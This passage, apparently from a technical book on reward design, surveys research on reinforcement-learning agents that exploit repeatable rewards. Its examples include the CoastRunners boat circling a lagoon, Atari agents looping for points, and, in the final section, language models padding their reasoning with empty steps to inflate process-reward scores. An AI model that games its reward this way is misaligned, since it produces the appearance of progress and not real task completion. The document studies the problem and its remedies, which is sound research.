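In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) made every reward negative for robots that handle objects. They warn that with positive learned rewards an agent may "stay alive" and never complete the task. Their program subtracts the largest reward found in the demonstrations from every reward, then sets anything still above zero to zero. On a simulated task of threading one part through another, their full method raised a robot's success rate from 14 to 92 per cent, though this doesn't measure the effect of the shift alone. In their simulated tasks, the robot reaches the absorbing state only by succeeding, so it can't escape the penalties by failing. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the robot might earn a higher total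 reward by dropping it.

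## Checkpoints that pay once: Pac-Man, mazes and chains

The remedies so far take back intermediate rewards, make them negative, or let rewards continue after the goal. A designer can also keep the rewards positive but give each one only once per episode. The agent still gets early guidance but has no reason to go back for more. Zhai and colleagues support this approach with proofs of how much it reduces planning and tests in a video game and several mazes.

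### Why a single payment can't hold an agent

They define a one-way checkpoint as a rewarded state that the agent can enter at most once in an episode. A state is the whole situation, not only the agent's position. In *Pac-Man*, the player moves through a maze and wins by eating every food pellet before a ghost catches him. He can return to a square where he ate a pellet, but not to the situation before he ate it. The middle square of the corridor isn't a one-way checkpoint, because the robot can step off and back on. It becomes one if the designer replaces the reward for entering it with a coin worth 5 that disappears when the robot picks it up.

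An agent can collect each of these rewards at most once, even if it never reaches the goal. After the last one, staying away from the goal earns nothing, while a goal d steps away is worth γ^(d−1) × B. Going to the goal is then better at any discount factor above 0, however small the goal reward is and however large the checkpoint rewards were. In the earlier example of an oversized reward, an agent that could re-enter a state worth 100 never went on to a goal worth 10. If that state had given its reward only once, the agent would have collected the 100 and then walked to the goal.

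One-time rewards can still delay an agent. Suppose the robot is ten steps from an exit worth 100, a coin worth 5 lies behind the robot, and γ is 0.99. Walking straight to the exit gives a discounted return of 91.4. If the coin is two squares back, fetching it first gives 92.7, so the robot turns round. If the coin is three squares back, fetching it first gives 90.9, so the robot goes straight to the exit.

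Collecting a checkpoint could also make the goal unreachable, for example if the coin lay in a room whose door locked behind the robot. Zhai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent can reach the goal from every state.

### From the whole distance to the longest gap

Zhai and colleagues measure the benefit of checkpoints in rounds of value iteration. Each round spreads the value of a reward one step further back. If only the goal gives a reward and all values start at zero, then after k rounds the states within k steps of the goal have positive values and the rest are still at zero. An agent that starts d steps away has nothing to guide it until round d.

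Their example is a small grid with walls, where the start is eight steps from the goal. With a reward only at the goal, planning takes eight rounds. Two one-way checkpoints divide the route into stretches of at most three steps, so planning takes only three. By then, the next reward ahead has given every square on the route a positive value. The agent can find its way to each checkpoint in turn and then to the goal, although the goal's reward has not yet affected the value of the starting square.

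In general, checkpoints reduce the number of planning rounds from the length of the whole route to the longest gap between consecutive rewards. On a 100-step route with a checkpoint every ten steps, ten rounds are enough. If the designer leaves a 60-step gap in the middle, planning takes 60 rounds, however close together the other checkpoints are.

Zhai and colleagues prove this for tasks without randomness in which every route passes all the checkpoints in the same order. In such tasks, the agent also takes the shortest path. The result is about the number of planning rounds for an agent that already has a complete model of the task, so it doesn't directly measure how much practice a learning agent needs. But checkpoints should reduce practice too, since a robot moving at random finds a checkpoint ten steps away far sooner than an exit 100 steps away.

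### Pellets and survival in *Pac-Man*

Zhai and colleagues trained *Pac-Man* agents by Q-learning under four reward schemes. All four gave 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. They differed in the rewards for eating a pellet, a one-way checkpoint, and for surviving each step, which the agent can collect repeatedly. The table shows the share of games won after different amounts of training. Each figure comes from ten training runs, with 100 test games after each.

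| Per pellet | Per step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

The pellet rewards mainly made learning faster. After 500 episodes, agents with no pellet reward almost never won, while those that got 10 per pellet won more than half their games. By 2,500 episodes, the win rates of the three schemes without a survival reward were within 2.4 percentage points of each other. The reward for a single pellet could be as large as the reward for winning without doing harm, because the agent could eat each pellet only once.

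Adding a reward of 1 for each step survived cut the final win rate from 98.4 to 12.9 per cent. According to Zhai and colleagues, the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and was eventually caught. The repeatable reward distracted the agent but didn't trap it in an endless loop, because the ghost always took the shortest path to it and ended the game. An agent that could dodge forever would earn more than by winning if the discount factor γ were above roughly 0.9, but Zhai and colleagues don't state the value they used. The win rate was still rising when training ended, so slower learning may account for part of the gap.

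Zhai and colleagues find the same distinction in the rewards for the *Dota 2* agents. Destroying one of the towers that guard the enemy's base earned between 2.25 and 4.5, and destroying a barracks earned 6, more than the 5 for winning. They count these as one-way checkpoints, and count gold and experience, which earned far less, as repeatable. But if the 0.006 for gold applied to each unit, 834 units would earn more than a win.

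### Mazes, keys and the longer way round

The first of their maze tests used a single winding path on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal. In one version, it also earned 1 for each blue circle it reached, after which the circle disappeared. They trained 100 agents for each version and tested each agent once. After 18 episodes of training, 59 of the agents with circles reached the goal, compared with 6 of those without. After 36 episodes, the counts were 100 and 10.

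A second maze had three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors with matching keys. The agent earned a reward of 2 for picking up a key or opening a door, and it could not drop keys or relock doors. After 40 episodes, 90 of 100 agents with these rewards reached the goal, compared with 3 of 100 without them. After 160 episodes, all 100 agents with the rewards reached it, compared with 74 without them.

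When a task offers several routes, the agent may take a longer one because it has more checkpoints. Zhai and colleagues tested this in another maze, called 4-Door, with γ = 0.9 and the same rewards for keys and doors. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors, while the longest had at least three. After 3,150 episodes with a goal reward of 10, all 100 agents took a 24-step route that gave them a total reward of 12 from keys and doors. With a goal reward of 1,000, the average route after the same number of episodes was 12.2 steps.

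The difference comes from discounting. Arriving 12 steps earlier raises the discounted value of the goal from 0.9 to 3.1 if the goal reward is 10, and from 89 to 314 if it is 1,000. Before discounting, the long route collects about 8 more reward from keys and doors than the short one. If enough of the rewards come early, that can outweigh the gain of 2.2 from reaching the smaller goal sooner, but it can never outweigh the gain of 225 for the larger one.

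With the larger goal reward, the agents were slow to find the short route. After 150 episodes, every agent reached the goal, but in 22.5 steps on average, and the average didn't fall to 13 until about episode 1,550. The keys and doors led the agents to a working route early on, and the larger goal reward gave them a reason to shorten it later, which the smaller one did not.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that, in tasks with several routes, the agent will under certain conditions go to the nearest checkpoint it can reach directly, then to the next, until it can reach the goal directly. The proof covers only tasks in which γ + γ^h is at most 1, where h is the smallest number of steps between checkpoints. At γ = 0.9, checkpoints would have to be at least 22 steps apart, and at γ = 0.99 at least 459. (They state a second range of goal rewards for tasks where the sum is more than 1, but its lower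 limit is higher than its upper limit, so no reward satisfies it.) They point out that agents can succeed under broader conditions, and agents did succeed in the 4-Door maze, with six rewards on a route of 24 steps.

### Step penalties and rising rewards on a chain

Many tasks have no natural one-way checkpoints. On the 60-state chain that Sowerby and colleagues used, the agent can move back and forth any number of times, so any reward on the way to the goal is repeatable. They first compared three reward schemes without subgoals, at γ = 0.95. The first gave +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the second gave −1 for every step before the goal, and the third combined the two.

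They compare schemes by the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. Errors in the agent's estimates can easily hide a small gap. At the start of the chain, choosing the wrong action wastes one step. If only the goal gives a reward, that reward is worth 0.95^59, or 0.0485, from the start, and a one-step delay reduces this by 5 per cent, making the gap 0.0024. If instead each step carries a penalty of 1, the delay adds another penalty at the end of a 59-step walk. Discounted to the start, that penalty is 0.0485, so the gap is 20 times as large. With both the goal reward and the step penalty, the gap is 0.0509. In the experiment, agents learned much better with either of the schemes that penalised steps.

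Penalties also improve exploration. If all the agent's estimates start at zero, every action it tries soon has a negative estimate, so actions it hasn't tried look better. This has a similar effect to the optimism of R-MAX, without a special algorithm. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Koenig and Simmons that the number of steps Q-learning needs with penalties grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With a reward only at the goal, the number of steps can grow exponentially.

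As described earlier, subgoals slowed learning when each gave a reward of −0.7 and helped when their rewards rose towards the goal. To explain this, Sowerby and colleagues calculated the lowest discount factor at which the agent still prefers the right actions under each scheme. For the equal subgoals it was 0.951, essentially the chain's own 0.95, so the discount factor could not be lowered. For the rising subgoals it was 0.823. At that value, the weight of a reward halves about every 3.5 steps instead of every 14, so the agent can choose correctly by looking at much closer rewards. When every state had its own carefully chosen reward, the figure fell to 0.213. But another scheme with a reward on every state, chosen to have an action gap near zero, performed much worse.

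Finding the best rewards this way means solving an optimization problem with detailed knowledge of the environment, which Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, describe as impractical. They propose a rule that needs less information. It also keeps penalties from making a bad ending attractive, as they could in imitation learning. In a task with a goal, obstacles that end the episode and ordinary states in between, the rewards should satisfy

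obstacle reward < ordinary reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward.

The middle term is the return from wandering among ordinary states forever. The goal must be worth more than this return, and an obstacle must be worth less.

Rewards can be ranked in the right order and still lead to bad behaviour. Zhou and colleagues consider a grid where lava gives −1, each ordinary state −0.9 and the goal 0, with γ = 0.9. Wandering forever is then worth −9, so an agent far from the goal can do better by stepping into the lava. They sampled 1,000 sets of correctly ordered rewards for this grid, and 90.5 per cent led to a policy that was clearly worse than another, which reached the goal at least as reliably and quickly and avoided the lava at least as well.

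One approach to tasks with subgoals divides the states into tiers and makes all rewards zero or negative. The penalty for a single step in one tier must be larger than the total discounted penalty for staying forever in the next tier up. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward might be 0 at the goal and −1, −11 and −111 in the tiers below it. The agent then climbs as fast as it can and avoids falling back, so the checkpoints don't need to be one-way. But the penalties grow quickly. At γ = 0.99, the same three tiers would need something like −1, −101 and −10,101.

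The tiers also have to follow a route the agent can take to the goal without entering a lower tier. Suppose the robot is in a dead end where each step gives a reward of −1, and the way to the goal leads back through a state with a reward of −11. At γ = 0.9, staying forever gives a total discounted reward of −10, so the robot stays. The negative rewards then cause the same problem as a repeatable positive reward, because the robot stays near the goal instead of reaching it.

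### Taking the bonuses back after a success

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) rewards subgoals without encouraging the agent to take a longer route past more of them, by subtracting the bonuses at the end of a successful attempt. Its agents follow written instructions in a grid world called BabyAI, such as "put the red ball next to the green key". BabyAI itself rewards the agent only for completing the whole instruction. One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simpler instruction, such as "go to the red ball", and another learns during training which simple instructions help with which complex ones.

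The agent gets a bonus, λ, the first time in an episode that it completes a relevant simple instruction. Mirchandani and colleagues cite the circling bicycle as their reason for awarding the bonus only once. If the agent then completes the whole task, the program subtracts the bonuses from the final reward, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.99, if the agent gets a bonus of 0.01 at step 10 and finishes at step 30, the program deducts 0.01/0.99^20, or 0.0122. The two amounts are equal when discounted to the start of the episode, so a successful attempt has the same return as it would without bonuses. An agent that takes a detour to complete extra subgoals gains nothing and delays the final reward.

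Failed attempts keep their bonuses. If the program subtracted those too, every failed attempt would total zero, and an agent that had never succeeded would get less help from the bonuses. But an agent that keeps its bonuses by failing might prefer to fail. Mirchandani and colleagues prevent this by limiting the size of the bonus to

λ < γ^H × r_H / n,

where H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment and n is the number of simple instructions. To see where the limit comes from, suppose the agent collects all n bonuses at the very start and succeeds at step H. The deduction is then nλ/γ^H. If that were more than r_H, the agent would lose by finishing.

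In their simplest task, H was 128, n was 36 and γ was 0.99. The reward fell from 20 for immediate success to 2 at the time limit. The table shows how the limit on λ would shrink with longer episodes if the other numbers stayed the same.

| Time limit (steps) | Largest safe bonus |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.029 |
| 128 | 0.015 |
| 256 | 0.0042 |
| 512 | 0.00032 |

The limit halves about every 69 steps, so in a long task the bonuses may be too small to guide the agent. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the bonuses just as small compared with the final reward. Information about the task helps more. If a good agent never needed more than 20 of the 128 steps, the limit would rise from 0.015 to 0.39, because even its slowest success would come much sooner and earn about 17. Mirchandani and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning and seem to have relied on it themselves, since in one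 test with 36 simple instructions they used a bonus of 0.1, which is above the strict limit for episodes of any length.

ELLA learned faster than an ordinary learning algorithm in four of six kinds of task, with three training runs for each. In a fifth, with more than 1.5 million possible instructions, it was only slightly faster, because the agent rarely saw the same instruction twice and so had trouble learning which subgoals were relevant. ELLA made no difference in the sixth, where many instructions asked the agent only to pick up an object or open a door. Finding the object was most of the task, so the bonus for reaching it came barely before the final reward.

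### Remembering what the agent has collected

A one-time reward depends on the past, because the same move is rewarded the first time and not afterwards. An agent can't tell these cases apart if its inputs don't include what it has already collected. Suppose the corridor robot gets 5 for its first visit to the middle square, but observes only which square it is on. If half the visits in its experience were first visits, it would estimate the reward per visit at 2.5. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth for 2.5 a visit would seem to be worth 124 from the middle square, compared with 96 for leaving, so the robot would turn back for rewards that no longer exist. The estimate would fall as it made more unrewarded visits, so the mistake need not last, but it could waste a lot of training.

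The solution is to include in the state a record of which rewards the agent has already collected. The state in Zhai and colleagues' mazes already included this record, because the agent could see which circles were left. The corridor needs one extra bit, which doubles its 11 states to 22. For n checkpoints, there are n + 1 possible records if the agent must collect them in a fixed order and 2^n if it can collect them in any order, which is more than a million for 20 pellets. With ELLA's 36 simple instructions, there could be almost 70 billion. Mirchandani and colleagues add the full history to the state in their proof, but in practice they use a neural network that retains information from earlier observations.

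The standard way to write down such a record is a reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a small set of states with rules for moving between them. A labelling function turns each step into a list of events, such as "has reached the coffee machine". The events determine the reward machine's next state, and its current state determines the rewards. In the paper's main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The reward machine starts in a state where arriving at the office earns nothing. When the robot gets the coffee, the reward machine moves to a second state, where arriving at the office earns 1 and ends the episode. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

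A reward machine for the corridor would also need two states before the exit. In the first, reaching the middle square earns the robot 5 and moves the machine to the second, where the square gives no reward. No rule leads back to the first state, so the robot can't collect the 5 again. A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count visits without limit, but a one-time reward requires only one change of state.

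The rewards depend on the robot's history as well as its position, but the machine's state records the relevant history, so ordinary learning algorithms work when given both position and state. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to help the agent learn more from each step. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, the program calculates what the same step would have earned with coffee, and the agent learns from both versions. It may therefore know the way to the office before it first finds the coffee.

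Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each change in the machine's state, with a bonus for making that change. It can miss the best route, much as the agents in the 4-Door maze did. The policy for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one would make the whole trip shorter, because it doesn't account for what comes next.

Researchers still use these ideas. Chen, Qin and colleagues' 2026 incremental scheme for visual tasks relies on a record of this kind. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) studies reward machines when the program can't detect events reliably. Its machines have one state for success, one for failures the agent can't recover from, and others that record how far the agent has got.

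One false detection can move the machine to the wrong state. If the program wrongly detected coffee on 1 per cent of steps, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one error in 100 steps. After such an error, the machine would reward the robot for arriving at the office without coffee. Detection accuracy also mattered when Mirchandani and colleagues reduced the number of examples used to train ELLA's classifier. With 2,000 examples ELLA learned as well as with 15,000, but with 100 the classifier was right only 66 per cent of the time, and the bonuses were too unreliable for the agent to learn properly.

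## Video-game agents that collect points instead of finishing

Zhai and colleagues chose the rewards for their *Pac-Man* agents themselves. Researchers who train agents on video games often use the game's own score instead, which saves them from designing a reward. But game makers design scores for people, who usually try to finish a race or rescue a character whether or not the points encourage it. An agent learns only from the points. If it can keep collecting points in one part of the game, it may never have a reason to leave.

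### The *CoastRunners* boat

The best-known example comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing web game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

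The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

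### Unpaid and underpaid goals

Whether any discount factor could have made the boat finish depends on the reward for finishing, which was probably zero. OpenAI mentions no bonus for crossing the line but doesn't rule one out. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which accompanies a textbook on value alignment, states that the score did not reward finishing. This is weak confirmation, because the account is second-hand and wrongly calls *CoastRunners* an Atari game.

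If so, the terminal reward B was 0. The condition for staying, B/r < γ^(−(d−1))/(1 − γ), then holds at every discount factor and every distance, because the left side is 0 and the right side is always positive. Even a boat beside the finish would gain nothing by crossing it, and would lose any points it could still collect. It might still cross by accident while chasing a target. The corridor robot's exit, by contrast, gives a reward of 100, so a smaller reward on the square, a shorter corridor or a better discount factor can make leaving worthwhile.

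Several of the earlier remedies also fail when reaching the goal earns no reward, so the designer has to add one. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so the boat would keep circling. Rewarding each target only once would stop the circling, but after the boat had hit them all, it would still get no reward for finishing.

DeepMind (2020) instead describes the reward for hitting green blocks as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description fits a task where a designer has added extra rewards to an existing reward for finishing. Making the extra rewards potential-based would then restore the intended behaviour. In OpenAI's account, however, the points came from the game itself, and there was no separate reward for finishing.

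If the game awarded a bonus for finishing, the bonus was too small, because looping scored more than any normal race. Suppose a human run scored 100 and the agent scored 120. Raising the bonus by more than 20 would have put the human run ahead in undiscounted score. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus 1,000 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its full value.

OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all players finish the course, or infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. It also suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from circling. That may be optimistic, because praise from Knox and Stone's trainers also led agents to loop.

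A goal can also yield too little reward per step because the agent can't return to it often. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an agent that runs forever and maximizes its average reward per step. It goes from a waiting state to a stepping stone, then to the goal, and back to the waiting state. The goal gives a large reward, M, and the stepping stone gives −1. Suppose a designer mistakenly sets the stepping stone's reward to M/20, and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the waiting state. A full trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns about M/97 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns M/20 per step, nearly five times as much, so the agent stays there and gets the lowest possible average reward by the true rewards.

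Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices between clips of an agent can keep the agent from its goal. People prefer clips that leave the agent better placed to reach the goal, and the learning program treats being well placed as a reward in itself. In one of their examples, an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of a ladder.

### Renewable points in Atari games

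*Montezuma's Revenge* is one of about 60 Atari games that researchers use as a standard test. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained two agents, Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, on 61 of these games. Both agents build on DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from the screen image. The agents practised each game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

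In five games, an agent got stuck in a loop of collecting small rewards. In *Bank Heist*, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar behaviour in *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*. In *Kangaroo*, the agent learned to collect easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next.

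The table shows Rainbow-IQN's average score after 5 minutes of play, after 30 minutes and with no time limit. It includes *Atlantis* and *Enduro*, where the agent has no such loop, for comparison.

| Game | Beginner | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit | World record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank Heist* | 753 | 1,412 | 1,412 | 1,412 | 82,058 |
| *Kangaroo* | 3,035 | 9,567 | 9,567 | 9,567 | 1,424,600 |
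| *Krull* | 2,666 | 9,410 | 9,410 | 9,410 | 104,100 |
| *Tutankham* | 168 | 288 | 288 | 288 | 5,384 |
| *Elevator Action* | – | 12,455 | 77,010 | 77,010 | – |
| *Atlantis* | 29,028 | 130,475 | 839,433 | Still scoring after 100 hours | 10,604,840 |
| *Enduro* | 861 | 373 | 2,317 | 5,147 | 9,500 |

Rainbow-IQN beat the beginner-level human baseline in all four loop games that have one. Earlier papers had used this baseline to claim superhuman play. But measured against the world records, Rainbow-IQN's scores in those games ranged from 0.7 per cent in *Kangaroo* to 9 per cent in *Krull*.

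These four scores were the same after 30 minutes as after five, so the games must have ended or stopped giving points within the first five minutes. In *Elevator Action*, the agent scored about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five, which is what a steady loop would produce. But a score that grows with time does not prove there is a loop, because the same sixfold rise appears in *Atlantis* and *Enduro*, where a good player should stay in the game. Earlier papers had used limits of either 5 or 30 minutes, so a reader comparing two of them could mistake extra time for better play.

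Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the time limit and stopping a game early only after five minutes without reward. This stops an idle agent, but an agent that keeps collecting rewards in a loop would never trigger the rule.

### Why agents stay where progress pays more

The world records show that these loops earned far fewer points than the best play. Agents stay in them partly because of a learning trap. They find the loop first, and once they learn that it earns points, they mostly repeat it, so their estimates for the rest of the game stay poor for lack of practice. In *Bank Heist*, Rainbow-IQN averaged 1,325 points after 50 million frames and only 1,412 after 200 million.

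Random moves rarely get an agent out of a loop of collecting points, as in the chain tasks described earlier, and here the agent chose each move from 18 joystick actions instead of two. Agents don't always fall into the loop early in training. In *Elevator Action*, Rainbow-IQN still scored nothing after 50 million frames, then averaged 43,490 points by 100 million.

Another reason is reward clipping. Some Atari games award single points and others award thousands. So that one learning program can handle them all, researchers often cut every reward above 1 down to 1 and raise every reward below −1 to −1. The agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

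Suppose an agent can earn 100 points every 20 steps by repeating a loop, while reaching the next level takes 200 steps and gives 5,000 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth 454 and moving on is worth 677, even if the agent earns nothing afterwards. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, which makes looping worth 4.5 and moving on worth 0.14. Even if the next level had an equally good loop, moving on would be worth only 0.74.

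Clipping caps the large reward for reaching the goal, so the agent maximizes its clipped rewards by repeatedly collecting small ones instead. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect that clipping made this problem worse in *Kangaroo*, where reaching a new level may give a larger reward than those the agent already collects.

The effect also occurs in *Bowling*, without a loop. Ten strikes in a row lead to one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. An agent earns more clipped reward by knocking the pins down one by one, so it learns to avoid strikes. Rainbow-IQN averaged 30 points, compared with 161 for the beginner. The researchers recommend methods that rescale rewards or values instead of clipping them, so that a larger reward still counts for more.

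### Whether later agents escaped the loops

Later agents made modest progress on *Bank Heist*. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four with scores between 1,213 and 3,668, or 1.5 to 4.5 per cent of the human record. The highest-scoring agent trained for 10 billion frames, 50 times as many as the others. Low scores alone don't show that these agents were looping.

The evidence for *Kangaroo* is more direct, because *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) reports how far agents climbed. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. Agents trained in the usual way stayed in a corner of the bottom floor and punched monkeys for points. Giving one agent the objects' positions as well as the screen image made no difference, so difficulty locating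 objects doesn't explain the failure.

Ye and colleagues' remedy starts with separate small policies for subtasks such as climbing. Hand-written logical rules choose which one to use at each moment. For PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, a neural network trains alongside the rules and shares control with them. The researchers then remove the rules, and the network continues training on the ordinary game. For DQN and its variant C51, the rules first control the game character, and the agent learns from recordings of that play.

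The table shows results for *Kangaroo*. The success rates come from 30 test games per agent.

| Agent | Reached floor 2 | Reached floor 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 0% | 14,592 |
| DQN | 0% | 0% | 14,822 |
| C51 | 0% | 0% | 13,854 |
| PPO with the rules still in place | 100% | 50% | 5,351 |
| DQN after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 114,665 |
| C51 after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 8,193 |

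The ordinary agents scored about as much as Rainbow's 13,242 in 2019, which shows that standard algorithms still fall into this loop. But PPO, DQN and C51 all date from 2017 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how the newest algorithms would do.

The scores also make it hard for an agent to learn to leave the loop. Pretrained C51 reached the top floor in every test game but scored less than an agent that stayed in the corner. An agent that starts in the loop and gradually learns to climb may therefore have to score lower before it scores higher.

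PPO avoided the loop when it started from a pretrained network. After the rules were removed, that network averaged only 2,754, far below the loop's score. With further training on the ordinary game, it averaged 131,842, about nine times as much as PPO trained from scratch. More training should have pushed the agent towards the loop if the loop had been the best policy under the training rewards, so this result is good evidence of a learning trap.

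*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) claimed that punching monkeys pays more in total than climbing to the joey. That holds for agents that climb poorly, such as pretrained C51, but not for the best agents of 2026. The set-up helped those agents somewhat, because the game restarted at the first level instead of moving on to a new one. An agent that reached the joey could therefore climb again for more points, much as Knox and Stone's robot could collect more praise after reaching the water.

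The same method raised PPO's average in *Donkey Kong* from 4,536 to 216,793, although results varied widely. It brought no clear gain in *Seaquest*, where the player commands a submarine and ordinary agents keep shooting enemies until their oxygen runs out. Ye and colleagues suggest that their rules or subtask policies for that game may have been poor. Their PPO agent averaged 3,247, while Rainbow-IQN, a stronger agent without any hand-written rules, had averaged 46,735 in 2019, slightly more than the beginner.

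## Language models paid for each step of reasoning

Developers who train language models on mathematics can reward a correct final answer, each correct step of the reasoning, or both. A model rewarded for every correct step may write correct but useless steps and never solve the problem, much as the *CoastRunners* boat circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Models that search the web or edit software can similarly repeat tool calls for reward without finishing the task.

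### From one reward per answer to one per step

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the partial solution, an action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the model.

In a typical round of training, the model writes several solutions to one problem. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the better solutions more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. One common version scores each solution by subtracting the average reward of the others from its own. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one scores +0.86 and each wrong one −0.29.

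Every token in a solution shares that number. If a solution has nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, training makes all ten less likely. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step. It is usually a language model itself, and it learns from examples of correct and incorrect steps, which are expensive to collect. According to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used collection, PRM800K, took 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step, and labels that step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

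PRMs work well for choosing among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM and used it to pick the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. Its pick was correct 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for the most common answer and 42.4 per cent for a single solution. PRM scores have proved harder to use as training rewards. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts when describing how they trained the reasoning model R1.

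### Forty harmless steps against a correct solution

Researchers who train language models usually leave out discounting. *EPO* (2025), for example, sets γ to 1 for agents that carry out household and science tasks in text. The return is then the sum of the step scores and the reward for a correct answer, and only the limit on response length keeps it finite.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the process reward model (PRM) gives 0.8 to any step without a mistake, including one that only restates the question.

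| Response | From the steps | From the answer | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in 5 steps | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 40 harmless steps, no answer | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 40 harmless steps, then the correct solution | 36 | 1 | 37 |

The short solution would beat the 40 harmless steps only if the reward for a correct answer exceeded 28. With room for 400 such steps, the reward would have to exceed 316.

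The highest-reward response in the table does include the answer. The steps of the solution earn as much as filler steps, so a model gets the most reward by padding until just before the limit and then answering, as in the earlier examples with a time limit. But a correct answer adds less reward than two more filler steps, so a model that is still learning gets a much stronger signal about padding than about mathematics.

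Even a PRM that makes no errors can score useless steps highly. If a partial solution can still lead to the right answer, it usually still can after the model adds "Let us continue". The cheaper labelling method would mark that step as correct, because its labels record whether a step spoils the solution, not whether it makes progress towards the answer.

### What the models wrote for the reward

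Gao, Xu and colleagues documented this early on in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and in one version each step also earned its score from a process reward model (PRM), a number between 0 and 1.

When rewarded with the PRM scores, the model wrote longer responses with many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they calculated nothing. As responses grew, the steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. The response to the sequence problem had a return of 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, it must have had more than 140 steps.

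Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM couldn't recognize meaningless repetition as bad. Their example suggests that it partly could, because it gave "Step ready" only 0.12 and "Step nothing" 0.13. But even these low scores were positive, so adding a step never lowered the return, as with the always-positive formula in imitation learning.

A limit on tokens also favours short steps. In 1,000 tokens, a model can write 25 steps of 40 tokens each, which earn 23.75 if each scores 0.95. It can also write 250 steps of four tokens each, which earn 30 even if each scores only 0.12. This may be why the steps became so short.

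The table shows the share of MATH problems the model solved when it always chose the most likely token.

| Reward in training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and PRM scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and PRM scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and PRM scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer and PRM scores with both | 31.44% |

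The 11.16 per cent figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance fell badly in later passes. A different learned reward, which scored the whole solution once at the end, left accuracy at 30.57 per cent. This points to the repeated rewards as the cause of the low accuracy, since learned rewards were not harmful in themselves.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

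reward for step k = min(score of step k − η, 0).

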